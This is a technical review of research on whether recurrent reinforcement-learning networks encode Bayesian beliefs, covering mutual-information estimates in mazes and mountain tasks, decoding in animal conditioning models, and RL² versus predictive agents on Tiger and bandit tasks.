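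In the Mountain Hike, the agent walks across a square map from near one corner to a summit near the opposite corner. The map is 2 units wide, and each step covers 0.1 units plus random noise. The agent observes only its altitude relative to the summit, with measurement noise of standard deviation 0.1. Its reward at each step is the true relative altitude, which is always negative, so the best route is quick and stays on the ridges. A single altitude reading fits every point along a contour line, so the agent has to combine it with its starting point and its moves since then. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the agent starts out facing one of four directions and never observes which, so it also has to infer its heading from the altitudes.

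Lambrechts and colleagues used deep recurrent Q-learning. The network takes the history as input and estimates a Q-value for each action, which is the highest expected return available after taking that action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted highest Q-value at the next step. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q-value, but during training it picks a random action 20% of the time. They compared five types of recurrent cell: the LSTM, two simpler gated cells (the GRU and the MGU), and two bistable cells designed for long-lasting memory (the BRC and the nBRC). They trained each type four times per task.

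### Mutual information and its neural estimate

If z is the network state and b the belief, their mutual information is

I(z; b) = Σ p(z, b) · log₂ [ p(z, b) / (p(z) · p(b)) ].

The sum runs over all pairs of network states and beliefs (for continuous quantities it becomes an integral), and p(z, b) is the probability that state z and belief b occur together. If z and b are independent, every ratio equals 1 and the mutual information is zero. A network state that always identifies the maze's layout provides 1 bit of information about the layout, and one that indicates the right layout 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits.

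Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the belief. An optimal agent in the shorter maze visits the 102 states equally often, so the maximum is log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits, of which 1 bit is the layout and 5.67 bits are the position. *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022), an earlier workshop paper, points out that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates leave mutual information unchanged, so experimenters do not need to know how a network stores the belief.

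The network state consists of dozens of continuous numbers, which makes the formula impossible to evaluate directly. The experiments therefore used the method from *MINE* (2018), which trains a second neural network to find a lower bound. Let T be any function that assigns a score to a pair (z, b). Then, in units of 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44 bits,

I(z; b) ≥ E_real[T(z, b)] − ln E_shuffled[exp T(z, b)].

The first average is over real pairs, in which the network state and the belief come from the same moment, and the second is over shuffled pairs, in which they come from different moments. A function that scores real pairs high and shuffled pairs low raises the bound, and the best possible function makes it exact. MINE uses a neural network as T and adjusts its weights to raise the bound. Lambrechts and colleagues used a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and trained it on 10,000 pairs.

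The bound can be loose if T is poor. Suppose the network state holds the layout perfectly and nothing else, so the true value is 1 bit, and T scores c when the network state and the belief agree on the layout and 0 otherwise. Real pairs always agree and shuffled pairs agree half the time, so the bound is c − ln((eᶜ + 1)/2) nats. This is 0.82 bits when c = 2 and 0.99 bits when c = 5. An experimenter who stopped training T too early would wrongly conclude that the network had lost part of the layout.

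According to *A Neural Network Algorithm for KL Divergence Estimation with Quantitative Error Bounds* (2025), existing theory does not explain whether methods like MINE find good approximations in practice. *CCMI* (2019) reports that the estimates are very sensitive to network size and training settings. The estimate can also be too high. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) guarantees a lower bound only in the limit of large samples, and Lambrechts and colleagues' formula for their final estimate averages over the same 10,000 pairs that they used to train T, so overfitting could inflate the estimate.

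### Information and return during training

The estimated information and the return both rose during training on every task. The table gives the correlation between them, pooled over all cell types and stages of training. Its last column gives the least information that Lambrechts and colleagues observed in the best-performing networks.

| Task | Best possible return | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Least information in the best networks |
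|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50 steps | 1.46 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 5 bits |
| T-Maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 5 bits |
| Stochastic T-Maze, 50 steps | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 4.5 bits |
| Mountain Hike | not given | 0.59 | 0.30 | not given |
| Varying Mountain Hike | not given | 0.60 | 0.62 | not given |

In the shorter deterministic maze, the estimates for optimal policies reached about 6.5 bits, close to the ceiling of 6.67. In the longer one, they reached about 7.0 bits, against a ceiling of 7.66. Lambrechts and colleagues consider the bound tight in both cases, but the gap of about 0.66 bits in the longer maze is not negligible and could come from the estimator or the network.

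The cell types differed in similar ways on return and on information about the belief. In the shorter maze, the LSTM had trouble reaching a high return and held much less information than the other cells, while the two bistable cells did well on both measures. In the longer maze, the GRU also had trouble reaching a high return, and its information rose more slowly. In the Varying Mountain Hike, the LSTM and the BRC did worst on both measures, and returns rose sharply as information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

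The pooled correlations are weak evidence that better belief tracking causes better returns, because almost anything that improves with training would correlate with return. Comparing cell types after the same number of episodes avoids this problem, but five types with four runs each provide little data.

The policy is also a confounder, because it determines which beliefs arise. An untrained agent may walk into the wall at the starting square until time runs out. It loses 0.1 at each step, and its belief varies only with the layout, so the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit, however good the network's memory is. Once the agent learns to walk down the corridor, its return and the mutual information both go up.

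In an appendix experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues also measured how much information the GRU held about the belief on histories generated with various amounts of random action, up to a fully random policy. A fully random policy produces the same distribution of histories at every stage of training. The information still rose, so changes in the agent's route cannot explain the whole increase. The information was lower when the actions were more random, which suggests that the networks encode the belief less well on histories unlike those their own policies produce.

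### Why five bits are neither necessary nor sufficient

An agent can act optimally in the T-maze by walking right until it sees the junction and then turning according to the layout. It needs only the layout and the current observation, which in the shorter maze amount to about 1.28 bits of information about the belief. Lambrechts and colleagues conclude that an optimal policy in the longer maze needs at least 5 bits. That is true of the networks they trained, but the task itself requires far less.

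The networks hold more information because they estimate Q-values, which depend on the distance to the treasure. In the shorter maze, the value of continuing correctly rises from 1.46 at the start to 2.41 halfway along and 4 at the junction. A network with accurate Q-values has to track its position even though its position doesn't affect its choice of action.

Five bits would not guarantee success either. A network state that recorded the position exactly but lost the layout would carry 5.67 bits, and the agent would still guess at the junction and average 0.71. A total in bits does not show which part of the belief is missing. *Echo of Bayes* instead reconstructs whole belief distributions from the states of trained recurrent networks, and reports close matches to the true ones in two environments.

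Dependence between the network state and the belief also does not show that the agent uses the information. Testing that would require changing the part of the network state that encodes, say, the layout, and checking whether the agent then turned the other way. Lambrechts and colleagues did not run this test.

### What can rise in a deterministic network

A more basic problem is that the true mutual information may hardly change during training. The network's state is a deterministic function of the history, and an optimal agent in the shorter maze can have only 102 different histories before it turns, one for each combination of layout and position. If each history produces even a slightly different network state, the state determines the belief, and the true mutual information is already 6.67 bits. A network with random weights would normally meet this condition in exact arithmetic.

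*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes this argument about how much information the layers of a deterministic deep network carry about its input. With common activation functions such as the sigmoid, the true amount is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones, so the changes earlier researchers measured during training must have been estimation errors. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) concludes that such estimates often describe the geometry of the network's states, as the chosen estimator measures it, rather than information in the strict sense.

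Computers round numbers, so a recurrent network can lose a memory when its trace becomes too small to store. Otherwise, the rising curves are best read as a measure of how much of the belief a modest neural network can recover from 10,000 examples. This measure is still useful because the agent must also recover what it needs from the network state. But the agent uses only a single linear layer, so MINE may find information that this layer cannot recover. The reservoir effect in the bandit experiments raised the same problem.

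### State variables that do not affect reward

Lambrechts and colleagues next added one or four irrelevant variables to each hidden state. Each variable follows a random walk, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it at every time step. The random walk's increments and the reading errors both have variance 1. The variables move independently of everything else and never affect the reward.

An exact observer could track such a variable easily. The belief about it is a bell curve, and after the first few steps its centre moves about 62% of the way towards each new reading. A recurrent network could do this with a simple running average.

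As training went on, the networks generally gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones. With four irrelevant variables in the shorter maze, the GRU still had more information about these than about the maze, because four random walks have much more entropy than the maze. The BRC was an exception. With four irrelevant variables, its information about the maze did not rise and its return stayed low. Even with one irrelevant variable, its information about that variable did not fall.

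The general result follows from the reward structure. If the belief has a relevant part and an independent, irrelevant part, then

Q(b_relevant, b_irrelevant, a) = Q(b_relevant, a).

Two histories that differ only in the irrelevant readings have the same Q-values, so a network can treat them alike without losing any return. A good agent needs to track the full posterior only if it must also predict the next reading of each random walk. In his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Lambrechts therefore distinguishes between summaries of the history that suffice for predicting Q-values, for optimal control and for predicting what happens next.

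An evaluation that scored these networks against the full posterior would penalize them for discarding useless information. An experimenter can avoid this by working out in advance which parts of the hidden state affect the reward and measuring the network's information about those parts separately, as Lambrechts and colleagues did. In the shorter maze, the GRU's information about the relevant and irrelevant parts kept diverging long after it had reached the optimal policy. This is consistent with training that keeps refining the Q-values after the network already chooses the right actions.

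The paper also suggests adding mutual information with the belief to the training objective to improve returns. The correlations do not show that this would work, and the results for irrelevant variables suggest that the objective should include only the relevant part of the belief.

### When the reference is also an approximation

In the mazes, Bayes' rule gives the exact belief. In the Mountain Hike, the exact filter would have to integrate over the whole map at every step, and the result would generally be a function that no finite list of numbers can represent. Lambrechts and colleagues therefore used a particle filter, which represents the belief by a set of sampled states called particles. Each update has three steps:

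1. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, choosing each particle with a probability equal to its weight.
2. Move every particle according to the agent's action, with separate random noise for each.
3. Weight each particle by the likelihood of the new observation at its position, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent reads an altitude of −0.50, and three particles are at altitudes of −0.45, −0.60 and −0.90. With a measurement error of 0.1, their likelihoods are proportional to 0.88, 0.61 and 0.0003, which gives weights of about 0.593, 0.407 and 0.0002. The third particle will almost certainly disappear at the next draw.

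The row of four squares from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how this can go wrong. After one move east without seeing the goal on the third square, the exact belief is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. Suppose a particle filter starts with nine particles, three on each ordinary square, and makes the same move. Each particle has a 10% chance of slipping west, so there is a 39% chance that none of them does. If none slips, three particles end up on the second square, three on the goal and three on the fourth square. Not seeing the goal eliminates the three on the goal, so the filter's estimate is 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which wrongly rules out the first square. If the agent again moves east without seeing the goal, and again no particle slips, the filter puts all its probability on the fourth square, where the exact probability is 0.736.

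More particles reduce this error. With 10,000, the typical error for the first square after the first move is less than half a percentage point. But in the Varying Mountain Hike the agent's orientation never changes, so once the last particle with a given orientation disappears, no later observation can restore that orientation. If it was the true one, a network that still gave it some probability would be closer to the exact belief than the reference is.

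Lambrechts and colleagues describe the particles as guaranteed to follow the belief, but this is true only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and their tables of settings do not include the number they used. The estimator also compresses the particles into a learned summary of 16 numbers. If the particles were independent draws from the exact belief, sampling and summarizing could only reduce the mutual information. But a real particle filter's errors depend on the history in more complicated ways, so even the direction of the bias is uncertain. The estimates can be checked against a known ceiling in the deterministic mazes but not in the mountain tasks, where an estimate of 4.5 bits could mean that the network encodes nearly everything in the belief or only a small part of it.

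## Conditioning tasks from animal learning: decoding beliefs from networks that predict reward

In the mazes and mountain walks, an agent's policy determined which beliefs arose, so it was hard to tell better memory from better behaviour. Pavlovian conditioning avoids this problem because the animal receives a cue and then perhaps a reward whatever it does. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks on three conditioning tasks that other researchers had first used with mice. They trained the networks only to predict reward, then compared the network states with the exact belief.

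### A reward that may not come

In two of the tasks, a mouse smells an odour and receives a drop of liquid 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The simulated version uses steps of 0.2 seconds, so the reward arrives 6 to 14 steps after the odour. The delay follows a bell curve with a mean of 10 steps and a standard deviation of 2.5. After the reward, at least 10 steps pass before the next odour. A reward follows every odour in Task 1, but 10% of the odours in Task 2 have no reward, and no signal marks the omission.

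The hidden state is the current phase (waiting for a reward, or between trials) and the number of steps spent in it, which gives 25 possibilities. In Task 1 the belief always puts all its probability on the true state, as it did in the deterministic T-Maze. In Task 2, the agent has to infer whether a reward is still coming. Let F(t) be the probability that a reward, if there is one, arrives by step t. After t steps without a reward, the belief that one is still coming is

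b(t) = 0.9 · (1 − F(t)) / [0.9 · (1 − F(t)) + 0.1].

Taking the height of the bell curve at each step as the relative probability of a reward there gives these values:

| Steps since the odour, with no reward | F(t) | Belief that a reward is still coming |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| 12 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 13 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 14 | 1 | 0 |

In the table, only the absence of a reward counts as evidence. That is correct for the trials as Hennig and colleagues describe them, because the waiting period still occurs when a reward is omitted, so the next odour comes at least 16 steps after the last one. But their transition probabilities for the Bayes filter leave out the waiting period when there will be no reward, so a new odour can arrive from the eleventh step. Under that model, the absence of an odour is evidence that a reward is coming, and the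 belief is 0.61 after 12 steps and 0.39 after 13. The reference belief may therefore be slightly wrong for the trials the networks trained on.

### Matching the prediction errors

Each network was a GRU, usually with 50 units, that received the odour and reward signals and produced an estimate V of the discounted future reward. Training used temporal-difference learning, which adjusts the estimate according to the reward prediction error

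δ = r + γ · V(next step) − V(this step),

with γ = 0.93. The error is positive when events turn out better than the network predicted. For comparison, Hennig and colleagues built a model that receives the exact belief and learns one weight per hidden state. Its estimate is the sum of the weights multiplied by the beliefs. In a task without actions, the true value has exactly this form, so the model can learn it perfectly.

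The response of dopamine neurons to reward in mice resembles a prediction error. Earlier recordings showed that this response was weaker for later rewards in Task 1 and stronger for later rewards in Task 2. The belief explains this difference, because if no reward has come by step 13, a reward at step 14 is certain in Task 1 but has a probability of 0.30 in Task 2.

The trained networks reproduced both patterns, and their errors at the time of reward were nearly identical to those of the belief-based model. The close match shows that the networks had learned accurate values, but it is weak evidence about how they did so. Networks with only two units also matched these errors, although the belief has 25 components.

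### Reading the belief from the network state

Hennig and colleagues next fitted a linear decoder, which predicts each component of the belief as a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They scored it on new trials by R², the share of the belief's variance that the decoder explains. The table gives means over 12 networks per task.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
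| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Before fitting the decoder, they added noise to each unit equal to 5% of its normal variation. The noise keeps the decoder from exploiting tiny differences between network states, which complicated the mutual-information estimates in the mazes. A second decoder predicted the true hidden state instead of the belief. On average, no decoder without access to the hidden state can predict it better than the exact belief does, and the trained networks came close to that limit.

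The rise in R² is informative because the training target is a single number, while the belief consists of 25 numbers. However, the target changes from step to step, so a network that predicts it accurately has to track elapsed time, which is most of what the belief contains in these tasks. The average R² also does not show how well the decoder recovers the more interesting part of the belief, the growing doubt about whether a reward will come.

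Hennig and colleagues trained networks with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units, and the belief was harder to decode from the states of the smaller ones. They conclude that a network can predict value without a belief-like representation. That conclusion is right for linear codes, but part of the effect comes from the measure itself. A linear decoder with two inputs can produce only points on a plane, while the beliefs in this task vary along many more dimensions. A single unit that counted the steps since the last odour could carry much of the information about the hidden state and still have a low R². A flexible nonlinear decoder might recover more from the small networks.

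Networks with fixed, random recurrent weights were a harder test for the method. Hennig and colleagues trained only the output weights of these networks. When the random weights were suitably scaled, the networks predicted value nearly as well as the fully trained ones, and linear decoders could recover the belief from them. The same reservoir effect appeared in the bandit experiments.

### How the network state changes over time

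Between trials, once the minimum gap has passed, the belief stays at a fixed point until the next odour. In Task 2, it returns to the between-trials states at step 14 if no reward comes. Hennig and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the networks. They gave each network an odour, then no further input, and counted the steps until the network's state returned to its fixed point. They called this count the odour memory and measured a reward memory in the same way.

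A network that tracks the belief should have a longer odour memory than reward memory, because rewards can arrive up to 14 steps after an odour but the minimum gap after a reward is 10 steps. This was true of every trained network. The odour memory was also longer in every Task 1 network than in any Task 2 network. This fits the tasks, since Task 1 never omits a reward and so a network does not need to stop predicting one at step 14. In the best random networks, the response lasted about 200 steps after an odour, and the two memories did not differ on average.

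Dynamics therefore distinguished trained from random networks better than decoding did, but they don't distinguish a belief from every other learned solution. Even the two-unit networks, whose states resembled the belief least on the decoding test, had a longer odour memory than reward memory.

In the third task, rewards were small or ten times larger, and the size stayed the same for blocks of five trials. The block type was hidden until the first reward. The trained networks again matched the belief-based model's prediction errors, and their states followed separate paths in the two block types. The reference belief was only approximate here, because it used only the size of the most recent reward and ignored the fixed block length. After the fifth trial of a block, an exact belief would assign equal probability to the two block types, but the reference still assigned almost all of the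 probability to the old one. Hennig and colleagues left the first trial of each block out of the state-decoding analysis for this reason.

### When the agent has to act

A network that predicts reward makes no decisions, so these tasks cannot show whether a decodable belief guides them. *Neural mechanisms of flexible perceptual inference* (Schwarcz, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which beliefs should guide decisions. Each trial begins in an unsafe state and changes to a safe one at a random time. At each step the agent hears either a tone ("go") or silence ("no-go"), and it gets a reward only if it acts after the change. The tone always plays in the safe state, but it also plays in the unsafe state with probability θ, where it is misleading. θ stays constant for a block of trials and then changes without warning.

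Silence proves that the state is still unsafe, so the agent has to decide how many tones in a row are enough to conclude that it has become safe. Suppose that the state becomes safe with probability 0.1 per step and the agent knows θ. After a silence, it takes three tones to bring the belief in safety to 0.87 if θ = 0.3, but seven if θ = 0.7. In the actual task the agent does not know θ, and a long run of tones could mean either that the state is safe or that the tones have become less reliable, so the agent has to infer the state and θ together.

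Schwarcz and colleagues trained 17 mice to lick a spout when they judged it safe. The mice waited longer in blocks with higher θ (correlation 0.83). On the first trial of a new block, their waiting times matched the new block better than the old one, before any reward or failure in that block could teach them to change. In a separate group of seven mice, this first-trial difference was significant only after extended training.

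An agent that used the Bayesian belief showed the same first-trial adaptation. Schwarcz and colleagues call its policy Bayes-optimal, but it uses several approximations. The filter allows θ to change at any step instead of only between trials, and the policy picks the waiting time with the best reward rate averaged over the current belief about θ. It does not solve the Bellman equation, so it does not account for what waiting might reveal about later trials. These approximations appear to lose little reward, because the agent earned nearly as much as one that was told θ.

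The ten trained LSTMs, each with 100 units, also came close to this performance. To compare decisions step by step, Schwarcz and colleagues let the network act and ran the Bayesian calculation on the resulting history. They calculated a decision variable, the belief that the state is safe minus the belief at which the Bayesian agent would act. A linear decoder recovered this variable from the network's state with an R² of 0.993.

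That score alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a decoder could also recover the output of a much simpler model, based on running averages, with an R² of 0.84. The updates provide better evidence. When a silence follows a run of tones, a running average of how often tones occur falls, but the Bayesian estimate of θ rises because the silence shows that all the preceding tones were misleading. The component of the network state that tracked θ followed the Bayesian pattern, hardly changing during most of the run and rising after the silence.

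A navigation study by Zhang, Pitkow and Angelaki, *Inductive biases of neural networks for generalization in spatial navigation* (2022), likewise concerns the form of the update. In networks divided into specialized modules, the learned update resembled a weighted average of a prior estimate and a new observation. For normally distributed errors, Bayes' rule gives the weights exactly:

new estimate = prediction + K · (observation − prediction), with K = σ²(prediction) / [σ²(prediction) + σ²(observation)].

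If the prediction is 10 with variance 4 and the observation is 15 with variance 1, then K = 0.8 and the new estimate is 14. An experimenter can distinguish this rule from an average with fixed weights by making the observations noisier and checking whether K falls by the right amount.

### A belief can be decodable and still not guide action

Schwarcz and colleagues also tested networks with random recurrent weights and a trained output layer. Decoders identified the hidden state with 89% accuracy and θ with an R² of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.92 for the fully trained networks. Despite these similar scores, the random networks earned far less, and they acted sooner when the tones were less reliable, when they should have acted later.

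A random network's memory of earlier events fades, so after several tones in a row, when the agent has to decide whether to act, the network's output no longer depends much on θ. The decoder's average score mostly reflects the other time steps, which are easier. Giving the random networks the true θ made them wait longer when θ was higher, but their waiting times remained erratic and their rewards fell short, especially when θ was high. Training the recurrent weights was necessary for good performance. Foucault and Meyniel also list recurrent weight training, along with gating and lateral connections, among the mechanisms that let a recurrent network predict well in changing environments.

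*Echo of Bayes* cites its close reconstructions of the belief as support for the hypothesis that learned memory performs approximate Bayesian inference. The random networks show why reconstruction cannot establish this without an untrained control, and why experimenters should report decoding scores separately for the moments when the agent has to decide.

As in the T-maze, even a perfect score at those moments would not show that the agent uses the information; only an intervention on the network state could. In Task 2, for example, an experimenter could stop a network 13 steps after an odour, when the belief that a reward is coming is 0.30, and shift the network state until the decoder gives 0.90. If the network uses that belief, its value estimate should rise and its prediction error for a reward at the next step should shrink. An equally large shift in a random direction should have much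 less effect.

Almost any shift in the network's state will alter the value estimate somewhat, because the estimate is a weighted sum of the units. The experimenter should therefore compare the size of the change with what the belief-based model predicts, and check that later updates also proceed from the altered belief. The shifted state should resemble states that the network normally visits, because otherwise a failure would be as hard to interpret as the reverse simulation test on the bandits.

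Hennig and colleagues cite a cruder intervention in animals, in which inactivating the prefrontal cortex of mice made the prediction errors in Task 2 resemble those in Task 1, as if the mice no longer accounted for the possibility that a reward would be omitted. The inactivation did not disturb their estimates of when a reward would arrive. This is good evidence that the region contributes to one part of the belief, although the mice had no decision to make in this task.

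*Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* reports that mice in a decision task inferred from past rewards which option was currently better. Manipulating dopamine activity with light indicated that it did not cause these belief updates, although it carried strong prediction-error signals and recordings alone could easily have suggested that it did.

Interventions can also give ambiguous results. In *Change point estimation by the mouse medial frontal cortex*, Murphy and colleagues damaged or inactivated frontal regions in mice performing a two-armed bandit task in which the better arm changed occasionally. They interpreted the results as evidence that these regions help estimate when a change will come. One reviewer objected that the mice with lesions adapted to changes faster than before, and that mice with both sides inactivated still detected them.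 The damage seemed mainly to make the mice less persistent between changes, which could happen even if the belief were intact.

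## Tiger, changing bandits and an oracle arm: does predicting observations give better beliefs?

An experimenter can also intervene earlier, by changing what a network learns from and observing whether its beliefs and behaviour change together. Kuo and colleagues did this on six kinds of task with exact baselines. They compared RL², which learns from reward alone, with an otherwise similar agent whose memory learns to predict the next observation and reward. Mikulik and colleagues had found that reward-trained networks seem to keep more of the history than the belief requires, and Kuo and colleagues wanted to know whether learning to predict would bring a network's memory closer to the belief.

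### Two agents and two training signals

Both agents receive the current observation, the last action and the last reward at every step. These inputs go into a recurrent layer of 256 units, which feeds a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 numbers, depending on the task. A small feedforward policy network then chooses the action. Because this network has no memory, everything the agent uses from its past must pass through the bottleneck, so the bottleneck is a natural place to look for a belief.

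RL² learns by advantage actor-critic, a standard method in which the network estimates future return and makes an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than estimated. The loss also includes a bonus for random behaviour. The gradient of the loss runs back through the bottleneck into the recurrent layer, so reward trains every weight in the agent.

The predictive agent has two additional networks, one to predict the next observation and one to predict the next reward. (Kuo and colleagues call them decoders, but they are part of the agent's training and not probes fitted afterwards.) Its bottleneck holds the means and variances of a few latent numbers, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The two prediction networks receive a random draw from these distributions and the agent's action. The recurrent layer, the bottleneck and the prediction networks together maximize a variational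 objective, the evidence lower bound:

L = Σₜ [ log p(oₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) + log p(rₜ₊₁ | mₜ, aₜ) − 0.01 · KL(qₜ ‖ qₜ₋₁) ]

Here qₜ is the distribution in the bottleneck after step t, and mₜ is the random draw from it. The first two terms are high when the agent assigned high probability to what happened next. The third is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution moved since the previous step. If a mean shifts by one standard deviation and the variance stays the same, the divergence is 0.5, and the weight of 0.01 reduces the penalty to 0.005.

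The random draw and the penalty both discourage the agent from storing unnecessary information. The draw blurs fine distinctions, and the penalty applies to any change in the bottleneck. Recording the order of heads and tails, for instance, would add to the penalty without improving the forecast of the next flip.

The penalty compares the new distribution with the old one, so it leaves out the Bayes filter's prediction step. In a task where the hidden state changes on its own, this pulls the new distribution slightly towards an outdated belief. At a weight of 0.01, the prediction terms should usually outweigh the penalty.

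The gradient of this objective never reaches the policy network, and the actor-critic gradient trains only the policy network. Reward still affects the memory indirectly, because the policy determines which histories the agent learns from.

The design follows *VariBAD* (2019), an agent for tasks whose hidden part stays the same throughout. Its developers found that sending the reward gradient through the encoder, which summarizes the history, was usually unnecessary, and their trained agent acts without its prediction network. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VariBAD as an extension of memory-based agents such as RL² that gives the policy an explicit measure of its uncertainty about the task. Kuo and colleagues adapted the approach to hidden states that change, and gave RL² a bottleneck of the same size for a fair comparison. The additional networks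 lengthen training by 30–40%.

### Six kinds of task with small beliefs

| Task | Hidden state | Exact belief | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | Success rate of each arm | Four counts | 40 |
| Changing bandit (three settings) | Whether each arm is in its better or worse state | Two probabilities | 300 |
| Stationary Tiger (two settings) | Side the tiger is on | One probability | 20–30 |
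| Dynamic Tiger (two settings) | Side the tiger is on, which may change | One probability | 30–40 |
| Oracle bandit | Which of ten arms is the target | Ten probabilities | 6 |
| Latent goal cart | Which end of the track is the goal | One probability | 30 |

All ten settings use a discount factor of 0.95. Where the belief consists of one or two probabilities, Kuo and colleagues divided the possible beliefs into a grid and found the policy by value iteration. The belief is then exact, and the policy is accurate up to the grid spacing. For the two-armed bandit they used Gittins indices, which again don't account for the end of the episode. The best policy for the oracle bandit follows directly from its rules.

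In the symmetric version of the changing bandit, each arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 in its better state and 0.1 in its worse one, and it switches state with probability 0.1 at every step. The belief about an arm therefore changes even while the agent pulls the other one. If b is the belief that an arm is in its better state, the prediction step alone changes b to 0.1 + 0.8b. For an arm that looks bad, with b = 0.10, the belief rises to 0.18 after one step, 0.24 after two and 0.30 after three, so the agent has to keep returning to arms it has stopped pulling.

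In the second setting, one arm pays 60% of the time in one state and 40% in the other, so its payouts reveal much less about its state. In the third, one arm switches state with probability 0.5, so its past payouts reveal nothing about its next one, and it has a 50% chance of paying each time. The agent only has to decide whether the other arm is currently more likely to pay.

The latent goal cart extends the comparison to continuous actions and observations. The agent sets the velocity of a cart on a straight track, and the goal is at +1 or −1. The agent observes its position and receives a reward equal to minus its distance from the goal, plus normally distributed noise. At the midpoint both goals are equally far away, so the agent can't learn from the reward which one is correct. At position x, the distances to the two goals differ by 2|x|, so the agent can learn more by moving away from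 the middle, even if it guesses the wrong direction. Kuo and colleagues describe the task as a simplified version of a benchmark in which a simulated cheetah must find out which way to run.

### When the tiger can move

Stationary Tiger keeps the familiar rewards but makes listening less accurate, with a growl from the correct side 80% or 70% of the time. The dynamic version also lets the tiger change sides. A figure caption in the paper gives 0.9 as the probability that it moves at each step, but the appendix, which lists the full transition probabilities, gives 0.1 for moving and 0.9 for staying. The appendix's values fit the rest of the description, in which old evidence gradually becomes obsolete.

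Take the easier setting, with 80% accuracy, and let b be the belief that the tiger is on the left. Starting at 0.50, one growl on the left raises it to 0.80. Before the next growl the tiger may move, so the prediction step gives

p = 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74.

If the agent hears another growl on the left, the correction step gives

b′ = (0.8 × 0.74) / (0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26) ≈ 0.92.

A stationary tiger would give 0.94. With the caption's figure, the prediction step would give 0.26 and the correction step 0.58, so a second growl on the same side would make the agent less certain. (The mistake would not change the best possible return, because a tiger that nearly always switches sides is as predictable as one that nearly always stays.)

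When the tiger can move, the correct belief depends on the order of the growls as well as their counts. With a stationary tiger, two growls on the left and one on the right give a belief of 0.80 that it is on the left, whatever their order. With a moving tiger, left-left-right gives 0.56 and right-left-left gives 0.84, because the most recent growls count for more. A network that had learned only to subtract one count from the other would pass the stationary version of this test but fail the moving one.

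Movement also limits how certain an agent can become. The belief never exceeds 0.964 at 80% accuracy or 0.924 at 70%, however many growls in a row come from the same side. Opening a door has a higher expected immediate reward than listening only when the belief is above 0.90, so the margin is narrow at 70% accuracy. In that setting, an agent starting from even odds needs four growls in a row from one side to pass the threshold. Even at the maximum belief, the expected reward for opening the opposite door is only about 1.7.

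### An arm that costs reward and gives information

The oracle bandit has 11 arms and lasts six pulls. One of the first ten arms, chosen at random, is the target and gives a reward of 5, while the other nine give 1. The eleventh arm, the oracle, gives a reward of one tenth of the target's number, so 0.3 means that arm 3 is the target.

An untried ordinary arm gives an average reward of 1.40, compared with 0.55 for the oracle, so an agent that considered only the next reward would never pull the oracle. The best policy is to pull the oracle once and then the target five times, for an average discounted return of 22.0. An agent that never pulls the oracle can average 12.4 by trying the other arms one by one until it finds the target. An agent that pulls the oracle but ignores its reward averages only 9.8. Pulling the oracle therefore helps only if the agent has learned to interpret the oracle's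 reward.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) had used a similar task in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, one of the papers that introduced RL²-type agents. According to Kuo and colleagues, that version gave the oracle's answer in a separate, structured code, which made it easier to learn. But Wang and colleagues list only the last action, the last reward and the time step as inputs for their bandit experiments, so their agents may also have had to extract the answer from the reward. They used LSTMs, whereas Kuo and colleagues' RL² has a plain recurrent layer without gates, so a failure of this RL² would not show that every network trained on reward alone must fail.

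### Where the returns differ

Both agents came close to the Bayes-optimal return in eight of the ten settings. Only the predictive agent came close in the other two, dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy and the oracle bandit.

On the oracle bandit, RL² learned to pull the oracle first but did not use the answer consistently. This may be because RL² has to learn what each of ten numbers means by acting on it and seeing whether its return improves. The predictive agent learns from every pull that follows the oracle, even a random one, because it is trained to predict whether that arm gives a reward of 5 or 1 after a given number. Once its policy network has learned that the oracle is worth pulling, it only has to pick the arm with the highest predicted reward.

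The network states of RL² fit this account. Kuo and colleagues fitted maps from each layer to the exact belief, and the average error was 0.0051 for the recurrent layer of RL² and 0.0645 for its bottleneck. The recurrent layer therefore generally retained the oracle's answer, but the bottleneck often failed to pass it on in usable form. Results varied greatly between training runs, so some runs may have come much closer to a solution than the average suggests.

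### What the bottlenecks contain

In the other eight settings, any advantage must lie in the representation. Kuo and colleagues used the state machine simulation of Mikulik and colleagues, with two useful changes. They took the test histories from the Bayes-optimal agent instead of the trained network, and they describe maps between the belief and a whole layer instead of a few of its principal components. The second change removes one possible cause of the poor reverse simulation in the earlier bandit experiments.

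The table gives the state dissimilarity between the bottleneck and the exact belief, in hundredths, for eight of the ten settings. Lower values mean a closer match.

| Task | Network to belief: RL² | Network to belief: predictive | Belief to network: RL² | Belief to network: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Changing bandit, symmetric | 0.19 | 0.21 | 2.38 | 1.09 |
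| Changing bandit, unequal rewards | 0.34 | 0.93 | 3.49 | 1.45 |
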